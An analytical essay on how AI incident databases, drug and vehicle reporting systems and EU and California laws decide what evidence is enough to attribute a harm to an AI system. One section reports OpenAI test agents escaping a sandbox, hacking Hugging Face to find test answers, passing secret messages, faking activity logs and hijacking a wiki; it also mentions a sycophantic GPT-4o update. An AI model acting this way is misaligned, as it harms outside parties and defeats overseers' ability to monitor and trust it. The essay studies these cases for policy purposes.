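# Evidence standards for attributing harms to AI systems in incident databases

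## What AI incident databases record

An AI incident database is a public collection of reports that an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The entries vary widely. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 that one database added between May and July 2026, including a robotaxi that reportedly obstructed an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, a law firm's bankruptcy motion that reportedly contained AI-generated errors, and a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke.

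AI incident databases are modeled on aviation, where investigators examine accidents and archive their findings so that manufacturers and airlines can prevent similar accidents. The AI databases archive incidents too, but mostly without investigators. They rely largely on news stories, court filings and company statements, and in most cases nobody with access to the system's logs publishes an account of what went wrong. An editor who writes that a chatbot gave dangerous advice and that a man fell ill as a result therefore has to decide how much of that sentence the sources support. Researchers who later count such entries rely on the editor's decision.

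### The collections

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began what became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, as McGregor (2026) recounts in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation founded for the purpose, runs it. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review submissions. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, the number used in the title of McGregor's slides *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). In September 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was Incident 1697. This number only roughly indicates how many incidents the database holds, since editors sometimes merge duplicates and retire a number. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than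 half of all those numbered so far.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on about 1,000 clusters of stories that mention AI. Language models then classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, first from a summary and then from the articles themselves. The cluster gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles, and the published steps do not include a human reader.

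The OECD's AIM is much larger than the AIID, but the two totals do not measure the same thing. On 5 December 2026 the AIM page, subtitled "Automated media discourse monitor", listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The models had classed five of that day's eight newest entries as hazards, including a speech by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had set up against future code-breaking. The previous day's entries included the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice.

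A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes submissions from the public. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, open, public-interest initiative. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, a 2025 analysis of 202 of its cases, describes it as the largest crowdsourced collection of AI incidents. The 202 cases include confirmed harms, but also controversies in which a system had only drawn public criticism or a government inquiry.

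The MIT AI Incident Tracker gathers no reports of its own, though it is often listed beside these three. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes the tracker's pipeline, built by the company Arcola AI, in which a language model reads the AIID's reports and classifies 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and harm. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 kinds of harm, each on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic.

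How far those ratings can be trusted depends partly on how well people agree on them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched or beat that figure when compared with the labels the two reviewers settled on after discussion, but the figure is low and the sample is tiny. The reviewers were also told to use only the AIID's reports, so even perfect agreement would show only that different readers classify the same documents alike, not that the documents are true.

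### "Alleged" and "leads to"

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event", affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system "is implicated". "Alleged" means that a claim can be included even if no court, regulator, investigation or admission has established it. "Near harm" covers events that stopped short of harm because something outside the system intervened. "Implicated" means that the system played an important part in the chain of events. As a rough check, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The word does not mean that the system was the sole cause, that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

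The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm are classed as hazards. Read literally, the incident definition sets a higher bar than one that includes alleged harm, since the harm must have occurred and the AI system must have helped bring it about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) observes that most definitions written for policy tie incidents to realised harm in this way. The EU's AI Act uses the same causal phrase to define a "serious incident" and sets reporting deadlines of between two and fifteen days. Unlike an archive of public claims, a law has to specify when someone's duty begins,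 and an allegation alone is a poor trigger for that.

Most of the difference disappears in the OECD monitor's daily operation. Its models work from news text, so in practice "leads to" means that an article describes the AI system as leading to harm. Some labels reflect this looser reading. In one recent entry, a scammer had approached an 81-year-old man in Taiwan with AI-generated pictures, but bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money. The model classified the case as an incident, even though its automated explanation described the harm as "narrowly averted". (The AIID would accept a case like this as near harm, and its guide uses a very similar scam as an example.) In another entry, the AI system had prevented the harm, and the model still classified the case as an incident, stretching the definition to cover "prevention of harm". Two labels can't establish the overall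 error rate, but they show that a strict definition doesn't guarantee that every entry meets it.

The AIID also distinguishes incidents from reports. A report is a source document, such as an article or a court filing, and an incident is the event that editors reconstruct from one or more reports. A lawsuit over a crash already in the database adds a report to the existing record rather than creating a second incident. In May 2026, the database held about four reports for every incident number in use.

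An issue is a hazard or concern about an AI system that is not yet tied to a specific harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed the category after a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue. Their example was at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The reports described a system in use and a plausible danger, but no known case of the system misidentifying someone. Without a second category, the editors would have had to broaden the definition of "incident" or leave the reports out. The proposal borrowed from computer security, where software vulnerabilities are catalogued whether or not anyone has exploited them.

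### Four claims in one report

A single news story about an AI harm can contain four separate claims: that the harm happened, that an AI system was involved, that the system contributed to the harm, and that something would have prevented it.

In a hypothetical case, a city housing office stops a tenant's rent subsidy, she falls behind, and her landlord evicts her. The local paper reports that "an AI" had flagged her as a likely fraudster. Her lawyer tells the paper that a human review would have kept her in her home.

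Suppose a lawyer reports that a tenant was evicted after an algorithm led the housing office to stop her subsidy. A court order is enough to confirm the eviction. To confirm that an AI system was involved, an editor needs something from inside the housing office, such as a purchasing contract, a log or a letter that names the software. The lawyer may sincerely believe an algorithm made the decision when a clerk applied a fixed income limit. Even if a log shows that a fraud-scoring model flagged the tenant, the flag may not have contributed to the eviction. The office may have stopped the subsidy because she never returned a form, without anyone reading the flag. To settle that, someone would have to see the record of the decision, and ideally learn what happens to tenants who miss the same form and have no flag.

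The lawyer's claim is about a review that never took place, so there can be no record of it. The closest evidence is how often reviewers in that office overturn other flags. The claim has some support if they overturn four in ten, but if they approve nearly all of them, a review would probably have changed nothing.

Each claim about an incident needs its own evidence. The court order documents the eviction but doesn't mention software. A well-documented eviction can easily make the rest of the story seem documented too. Evidence that a measure could have prevented the harm also doesn't establish that the AI system contributed to it. A month's grace before evictions might have kept the tenant housed even if the fraud model had played no part.

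The titles in Atherton's list express doubt about different claims. In one, a "Purportedly AI-Generated Image Reportedly Misled" the authorities in Daejeon, South Korea, who were searching for an escaped wolf. "Purportedly" covers the involvement of AI, and "reportedly" covers the effect on the search. The title about the surgical system states that the system was present and hedges only its contribution to the stroke. In the title of an entry on a suicide in Montreal, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "Allegedly" failed to intervene in earlier conversations. Readers may infer that an intervention would have saved a life, but that claim about prevention needs separate evidence.

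### Adverse events and suspected reactions

Drug regulators have worked with similar reports for decades. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, relies largely on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers about harms they suspect a medicine caused, and most of those reports arrive unverified. The field distinguishes an adverse event, which is any harm that occurs after someone takes a medicine, from an adverse reaction, which is a harm the medicine is suspected of causing. News stories about AI tend not to make this distinction.

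An adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Someone who takes an allergy tablet and breaks a wrist in a fall that evening has had an adverse event. If the doctor thinks the tablet made the patient drowsy, the fall becomes a suspected adverse reaction, even though the tablet may have had nothing to do with it.

An AIID incident is closer to the suspected reaction, because a source has to attribute some part in the harm to the AI system. A few titles still describe little more than a sequence of events. In one, a teenager allegedly consulted ChatGPT about attack options before trying to stab an officer at a police station in Tira, Israel. The title doesn't indicate whether ChatGPT's answers affected the attack.

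AI incident databases receive only the cases in which somebody already saw a connection between an AI system and a harm. None of them has a counterpart to the adverse event in drug trials, where investigators record harms to participants whether or not they suspect the drug, and compare people who took it with people who did not. Nobody keeps a similar record of everything bad that happens to people after they use a chatbot.

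### Recording without adjudicating

Recording a claim means preserving the fact that someone made it, along with when and on what grounds, without weighing the evidence to decide whether it is true. The first principle in the AIID's guide is that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". The OECD likewise states that it does not verify the accuracy of the articles its monitor draws on.

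The case for recording incidents before verifying them is mainly practical. Companies hold most of the evidence needed for verification, and McGregor argues that they have good reason to keep it to themselves, since plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain any candid written account of a harm. Governments collect little so far, and the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only for the most serious cases. A database that waited for verification would hold a small number of judgments and official findings, many of them years old when added. An entry can also be accurate even if the allegation it records is false, because anyone with the court file can check that a complaint made the accusation, whatever a jury later decides. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly accepts reports about medicines without proof that the drug caused the harm, because it treats them as leads for analysts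 to follow up.

Comparing AI incident databases to drug report databases makes the AI databases look slightly better than they are. A drug report is one of millions, and analysts mostly study the reports in aggregate. An AIID entry has its own page and a title that often names a company, and a reader who arrives from a search engine may well take "incident" to be a finding. Cautious wording helps only if the reader understands how much it qualifies the claim.

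An AIID entry is evidence that at least one public source described the event and that an editor found the source adequate on the event, the role of AI, and the harm or near harm. Support for any stronger claim has to come from the attached reports. An admission or a regulator's finding may establish one of the four claims without establishing the others. For example, a company that concedes its chatbot gave a wrong answer has not conceded that the answer injured anyone. An OECD entry supports only the weaker claim that news outlets ran stories that language models matched to a definition. In the MIT tracker, a model assigns severity scores based on reports that may be wrong.

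Atherton and McGregor caution that a lack of records is not evidence that a country or sector has had no incidents, because coverage depends on what journalists and editors notice. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, cited AIID figures in which reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, but the harm itself may have grown at a different rate.

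## Deciding how much evidence a report needs to be recorded

Every reporting system needs a rule for which reports to record. A strict rule excludes harms that can never be proven, while a loose one makes editors spend time on rumours and complaints about slow software. Most systems specify a short list of things a report must contain, but few require anyone to check whether the report is true.

### The AIID's five questions

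Atherton and McGregor give the AIID's editors five questions to ask about a report. Is there a specific event? Is an AI system identifiable? Did the system help to produce the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Is the evidence adequate? If the answer to all five is yes, the editors record the report as an incident.

An event can be a single occurrence or a traceable series, but not a trend or a general danger. Editors don't need to know the exact model, as long as a source establishes that some AI capability played a part. They judge the system's contribution with the rough but-for test, which works less well when several causes overlap. The test excludes cases in which AI was present but didn't contribute to the harm. For example, if a company's AI program exposes employees' data because someone set ordinary access permissions badly, the leak is out of scope because no AI component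 caused it. The harm must be more than an annoyance or an outage, though something as minor as an unjustified account suspension can qualify.

Of the guide's five questions, the one about evidence is the least demanding. Only one source has to support the essential event, and the editor has to be able to express the uncertainty "without turning the record into speculation". The guide sets no minimum probability, so a complaint drafted by a plaintiff's lawyer can be enough. The other four questions sort reports by the kind of claim they make, so a detailed false claim can pass them more easily than a vague true one.

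Atherton and McGregor also list material that editors should presume is not an incident:

- forecasts and thought experiments
- general criticism of a product
- model errors that stay inside testing or a private draft
- security demonstrations that nobody has exploited
- routine downtime
- stories in which AI is only a label or a funding goal
- aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events

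An editor can override the presumption if the source documents a concrete event. A legal citation that a chatbot invented is out of scope while it is in a lawyer's draft and becomes a candidate once the lawyer files it.

The database records some of the rejected material as issues. McGregor and colleagues gave the example of altered street signs that could fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. They said the choice between incident and issue depends mostly on whether someone alleges that the stricter criteria are met. A report can therefore change from an issue to an incident once one person says the harm happened to them, even if the technology has not changed.

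A report classified as an "issue" can have stronger evidence than one classified as an "incident". Suppose researchers show that a hiring tool marked down thousands of applicants from one ethnic group, but they cannot identify any individual applicant who was affected. Under the guide, their study is an issue. One rejected applicant's post about the same tool could be an incident, because the guide allows a firsthand social-media post when it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. A count limited to incidents would therefore exclude the study even if it included the post.

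### Drugs, devices and consumer products

In drug safety, a valid report has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and an adverse event. A patient's age or initials are usually enough to make them "identifiable", since the requirement is meant to show that a real person exists and to help analysts spot duplicate reports. None of the four elements concerns causation, because regulators assume that a doctor or patient who volunteers a report suspects the medicine caused the event. If an element is missing, regulators expect the drug company to ask for it.

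Many AIID incidents would fail that test because the guide allows the harmed party to be an institution or a "social system". For example, a fake video of a candidate has no equivalent of a patient. The drug rule can require a patient because medicines act on individual people.

The US rule for medical devices handles doubt about cause more explicitly. A manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration when information "reasonably suggests" that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, including through user error. It must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Uncertainty about the cause does not excuse a manufacturer from reporting, but it need not report if a person qualified to make a medical judgment reasonably concludes that the device played no part. The rule also provides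 that a report is not an admission that the device was at fault, which reduces the company's risk in reporting.

SaferProducts.gov, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission opened in 2011, is the database most similar to the AIID because it publishes unverified reports that name manufacturers. Submitters must describe the product and the harm or risk of harm, name the manufacturer, give an approximate date and contact details, and affirm that the report is true as far as they know. The commission doesn't guarantee the reports' accuracy, but manufacturers can comment or object. In 2012 a federal judge in Maryland barred the commission from publishing a report that linked a product to an infant's death, after the manufacturer sued under the name "Company Doe".

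### The legal triggers for AI

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and Article 55 requires them for the most powerful general-purpose models.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines run from that point. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), they run from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, which gives it less room to delay assessing the cause. A provider short of time can send an incomplete first report.

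Under the draft, a malfunction counts as a cause if the specific harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. The link can be indirect, and a malfunction still counts if human decisions come between it and the harm. For example, a system might misread a scan, and a doctor who relies on the result might choose the wrong treatment and harm the patient. Or a credit-scoring system might wrongly mark someone as unreliable, leading a lender to refuse them a loan.

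Two limits narrow this scope. The draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors, whereas the US device rule deliberately includes user error. Infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they interfere with those rights significantly and "on a large scale". So although the refused loan illustrates indirect causation, a single refusal would probably not be reportable as a rights infringement. A regulator would learn of the problem only after someone noticed that it affected many borrowers.

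This guidance does not seem to have been finalized. The European Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. A month later, it listed incident reporting among the guidelines it still had to develop, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The draft was still on the Commission's website in May 2026.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amending law that postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems (summarised in Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*). The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest start for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 73 is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical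 effect until the rules for those systems apply.

Under Article 55, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" already have to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the postponement did not affect this duty, and that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's draft on Article 73 does not cover these models, which have their own reporting template. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

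California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four categories:

1. theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury
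2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Only the category on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 use essentially the same definition.

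### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox with no open route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked the sandbox to the outside and moved between machines until they found one with internet access. They then attacked Hugging Face, reasoning that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation.

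Both companies agree that AI agents carried out the breach, and hardly anyone disputes this. People disagree about whether the law required a report, so the case is an unusually clear test of reporting thresholds.

The breach easily meets the AIID's five-question test. The exclusion for errors that stay inside testing doesn't apply, because the agents reached another company's servers. The OECD's monitor also recorded the event as an incident, with the machine-written explanation that a malfunction during testing "directly led to a cyberattack" (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026).

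In California, by contrast, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so the breach could have qualified only under the law's deception category. That category excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking, so KQED was too quick to report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

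In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each part of the category. They thought the exclusion arguably did not apply. It was uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest part to meet, because the financial damage was limited and no one was injured. They concluded that the law "arguably" did not require a report.

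Some of the missing evidence came out at the end of August, when two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That is much stronger evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had in July. It came out more than two weeks after the California hearing, and only because OpenAI chose to let the two organisations investigate. The log tampering supports Arnold and Llerena's earlier objection that SB 53 makes reporting depend on facts that only a report would reveal. But it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk, so the official may have been right about the law as written.

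The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable limit on the volume of reports, and OpenAI did publish an account voluntarily. But a company that discloses voluntarily also sets the terms of the disclosure. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

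In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. The journalist Foo (2026) quoted Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, had informed them "bilaterally" before going public. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies by October.

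OpenAI gave notice of the breach, but it may not have been required to. Fischer and Presta call the question unclear because the breach caused no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and no obvious serious harm to property. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches.

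A second obstacle concerns market access rather than severity. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and that the Article 55 duty is tied to market access. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase does not describe an accidental escape well. On this reading, the law could exclude a breach because the model had not been put on the market.

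OpenAI's later conduct has not made the threshold any clearer. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a formal incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover caused no measurable harm. Yet Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported the same month that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems.

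### Weighing a false entry against a missed one

These thresholds differ partly because mistakes cost different amounts in different places. A simple rule from decision theory makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C1 the cost of recording a false claim and C2 the cost of missing a true one. Recording the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the entry does damage only if it is false. Leaving it out has an expected cost of p × C2. Recording is the cheaper choice when

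p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

On a private early-warning list that only analysts read, a false entry wastes an hour of someone's time, which we can count as 1 unit of harm. Missing a true report might delay the discovery of a dangerous pattern, which we can count as 9 units. The threshold for recording the report is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If the same report goes on a public list that names the company, a false entry is more harmful, because the company can lose customers and the database can lose its credibility. If we count that harm as 21 units and keep the harm of a miss at 9, the threshold rises to 21/(21 + 9), or 70 percent.

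Suppose an editor estimates a 40 percent chance that the fraud model contributed to the tenant's eviction. For the early-warning list, the expected loss is 0.6 from recording the claim and 3.6 from omitting it, so the editor records it. For the public list, the expected loss from recording it rises to 12.6 while the loss from omitting it is still 3.6, so the editor leaves it out. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion that a report can belong on one list and not the other doesn't depend on them.

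The AIID is a public list that names companies, and it seems to accept claims whose probability is well below 70 percent. The justification is that an entry records only an allegation. If cautious wording reduced the harm from a false entry from 21 to 6, the threshold would fall to 40 percent, which the tenant's case would just meet. If most readers skip over "allegedly", the harm stays near 21 and the entry is hard to justify. So an editor should apply the rule to the claim readers will take away, which may be stronger than the written one.

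An editor can also seek more evidence before deciding. Under the public list's error penalties, leaving out the tenant's case is the better immediate choice, with an expected penalty of 3.6. Requesting the housing office's software contract and decision log would be worth up to 3.6 on the same scale if they settled the matter. Such checks are most useful for reports near the threshold and add very little for reports that are almost certainly true or false.

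The rule also reveals a problem in the Commission's draft. One of the draft's stated purposes for Article 73 is early warning, and reports go to an authority, not onto a public list. A false report should therefore do little harm, and the threshold should be well below 50 percent. But the draft can be read as requiring that the harm would more probably than not have been avoided without the malfunction. A 50 percent threshold makes sense only if a needless report does as much harm as a missed one. The device wording, "may have caused or contributed", suits early warning better. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar position without the formula, arguing that light reporting duties can cover a wide range of events and that lawmakers should save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

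The consequences of missing a true report or recording a false one vary. The first report of a new kind of harm is worth far more than the thousandth report of a familiar one, and a false entry does more damage to a small firm than to a large one. The estimates also depend on who makes them. A company deciding whether to report itself will count lawsuits and bad press as reasons not to, and it bears only part of the harm from staying silent, so it will set its threshold too high even if it applies the rule honestly.

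### Triggers based on exposure

A reporting rule can avoid relying on the company's judgment by not asking about cause. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver assistance system had been on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company had to report such a crash even if it was sure that the other driver was to blame. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact.

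Such a trigger is based on exposure, meaning that the system was in use when the harm could have occurred. The company needs to know only that there was a crash and that the system was on, and the vehicle usually logs whether the system was on. Nobody has to determine what would have happened without the automation, so the company, which has the most to lose, has little to interpret. The order also collects crashes that nobody blamed on the technology, which makes these reports the closest AI equivalent to adverse events in a drug trial.

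The drawback is that many of the reports turn out to be of little use. When the agency first released its data, in June 2022, companies had reported 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, and 108 of those had caused no injuries. Companies also report crashes in which someone drives into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light. In 2025 the agency relaxed the order for some less serious crashes.

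However, it is hard to know in advance which reports are irrelevant. If a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind fails to stop, the crash looks like that driver's fault, but fifty such crashes suggest a problem with the car's braking. If companies had to report a crash only when they judged their system to be at fault, they could review each of the fifty separately and report none of them.

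The same idea could work in the housing office. Suppose the office stops 2,000 rent subsidies a year, the fraud model had flagged 400 of those tenants in the month before, and the flag changed the outcome for 40 of them. A rule that requires a report for every flagged termination would bring in all 40, along with 360 that the model did not cause. One report in ten would then be true, which is just enough to break even with the early-warning costs above. A rule that asks officials to report only the terminations the model caused would bring in fewer false reports, but it would miss the cases that officials did not recognise or were unwilling to admit.

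For chatbots, the trigger would need to be much narrower. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot every week and 3 in 1,000 of them die each year, from all causes. That is about 5,800 deaths a week, and a seven-day window would include nearly all of them. A rule limited to suicides within a day of a conversation about self-harm would be more useful, but the road-safety order works because the car is present at the crash, whereas a chatbot company seldom learns that a user has died.

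Like every other duty to report, exposure triggers also depend on the company noticing the event. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for two months and posted roughly 18,000 messages there, according to The Next Web, and it was outside researchers who found them.

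## Establishing that an AI system was involved

Many sources attribute events to AI on weak evidence. A legal brief cites a case that doesn't exist, and readers assume that a chatbot invented it. A bank calls its fraud software "AI", and a customer with a frozen account blames an algorithm. Both the readers and the customer may be right. Atherton and McGregor accept as evidence a named system, an explicit admission, a technical description or a credible attribution. They warn editors not to infer a model or developer from corporate relationships.

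### Use, product and action

An editor has to establish whether anyone used an AI system, which product and version it was, and what it did. Sources often settle only one of these points.

The evidence of AI involvement is unusually complete in a case from New Mexico. In September 2026, the state's supreme court held a defence lawyer in contempt over a murder appeal brief that contained invented police testimony. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that the lawyer said he had prepared the filing with ChatGPT's help. The court said that ChatGPT had made up the testimony and the witnesses.

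In February 2025, lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell filed a brief with nearly 30 defective or invented citations. When the judge asked him directly, one of the lawyers admitted that he had used generative AI. But according to the AI Incident Database, the judge attributed the errors to either improper use of AI or gross carelessness, which left open whether AI had produced the citations.

It can also be unclear whether the system made a mistake. The OECD monitor entry *Denver Woman Wrongly Accused of Theft Due to AI-Driven Flock Camera Error* (2025) describes how police tracked a woman's car with Flock Safety cameras and wrongly accused her of stealing a package. The title refers to a camera error, but the machine-written summary doesn't mention a misread number plate. The cameras may have recorded the car correctly, and the police may have drawn the wrong conclusion.

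Versions matter because a product can change while its name stays the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o that made it "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI soon withdrew the update, so an editor who put a user's question to the same product a month later would have been testing a different system. A chatbot's answers also vary between attempts and may draw on the user's earlier conversations. Failing to reproduce a dangerous answer is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot never gave it.

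### Logs, admissions and findings

The best evidence is usually a log, a record that software writes as it runs. A good log includes the time, the input, the output and the model version. In the hypothetical case of the evicted tenant, a log could show that the fraud model scored her file, when it did so and what the result was, while a purchasing contract would show only that the housing office owned the model. Logs are less reliable if the system can tamper with them, as OpenAI's agents did, so an investigator would want a copy stored where the system cannot write to it.

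An admission that an AI system was involved is strong evidence when it is against the speaker's interests and the speaker was in a position to know. The New Mexico lawyer knew which program he had opened. A manager who blames "the algorithm" may never have seen it run, and may prefer blaming software to blaming a colleague.

Some technical traces identify the AI product involved. Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in images that its models generate, and a positive test is good evidence that one of those models made or altered the image. A negative test is much weaker evidence that AI was not involved, because many generators don't add this watermark and heavy editing can damage it. Other generators attach a signed record of origin to the image file, but a screenshot of the image doesn't preserve that record.

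A court finding is better evidence that an AI system was involved if the court had to decide that question. Judges can often resolve a case about invented citations without deciding where the citations came from.

### Style, labels, market share and detectors

Chatbots are known for inventing plausible citations, so an invented citation is a fair clue that one was used. The AI Incident Database's *judicial integrity* page lists an incident involving briefs "Reportedly Bearing Hallmarks of Hallucinations", with generative AI systems listed as implicated. AI may well be the most likely explanation for a brief full of invented cases, but people also misremember cases and paste from old drafts. A lawyer can also copy a false citation from an opponent whose chatbot invented it, and then truthfully deny using AI.

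The same problem arises outside the courts. The AI Incident Database's *ai research tools* page describes an October 2025 report by the accounting firm KPMG. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources. Anyone can repeat that check to establish that the citations are bad, but the database's entry says that the system and the extent of AI involvement "remain unconfirmed".

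Marketing labels are even less informative, because software sold as "AI" may only apply a fixed rule. A missing label doesn't show much either, since some companies use machine learning without advertising it.

Using market share to fill in a missing product name can attribute many incidents to the wrong product. Suppose 100 reports mention an unnamed chatbot, and one product accounts for 60 percent of chatbot use. If all chatbots cause harm at the same rate, an editor who assigns every report to that product will be wrong about 40 times. A researcher who later counts incidents by product will attribute all 100 to it.

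Detectors estimate whether AI produced a text, image or recording. How much a positive result means depends on how common AI material is among the items tested. Take a detector that catches 95 percent of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones:

| AI-written letters in 1,000 | AI letters flagged | Human letters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
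| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |

Error rates for AI-text detectors vary widely. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023. By the company's figures, it had caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written text. Newer detectors do much better on long, unedited passages, but their error rates there may not hold for a short paragraph that someone has rewritten. Even a correct flag on a legal brief would not show where a false citation came from, because a lawyer might have found the citation in an old draft and then asked a chatbot to polish the sentence around it.

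### A video that police judged by eye

In March 2021 the district attorney of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused a mother of using AI to fake images of girls on her daughter's cheerleading team. The alleged fakes included a video that appeared to show one of the girls vaping. The girl said it was false, and news outlets around the world reported it as a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person.

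The police had no forensic analysis, and an officer had judged by eye that the video was fake. Specialists doubted this, partly because vapour drifted across the girl's face, and the face-swapping tools of the time handled that badly. The Washington Post reported that by May prosecutors had conceded they could not prove the video was fake. The prosecution had dropped the deepfake claim by the time a jury convicted the mother of harassment.

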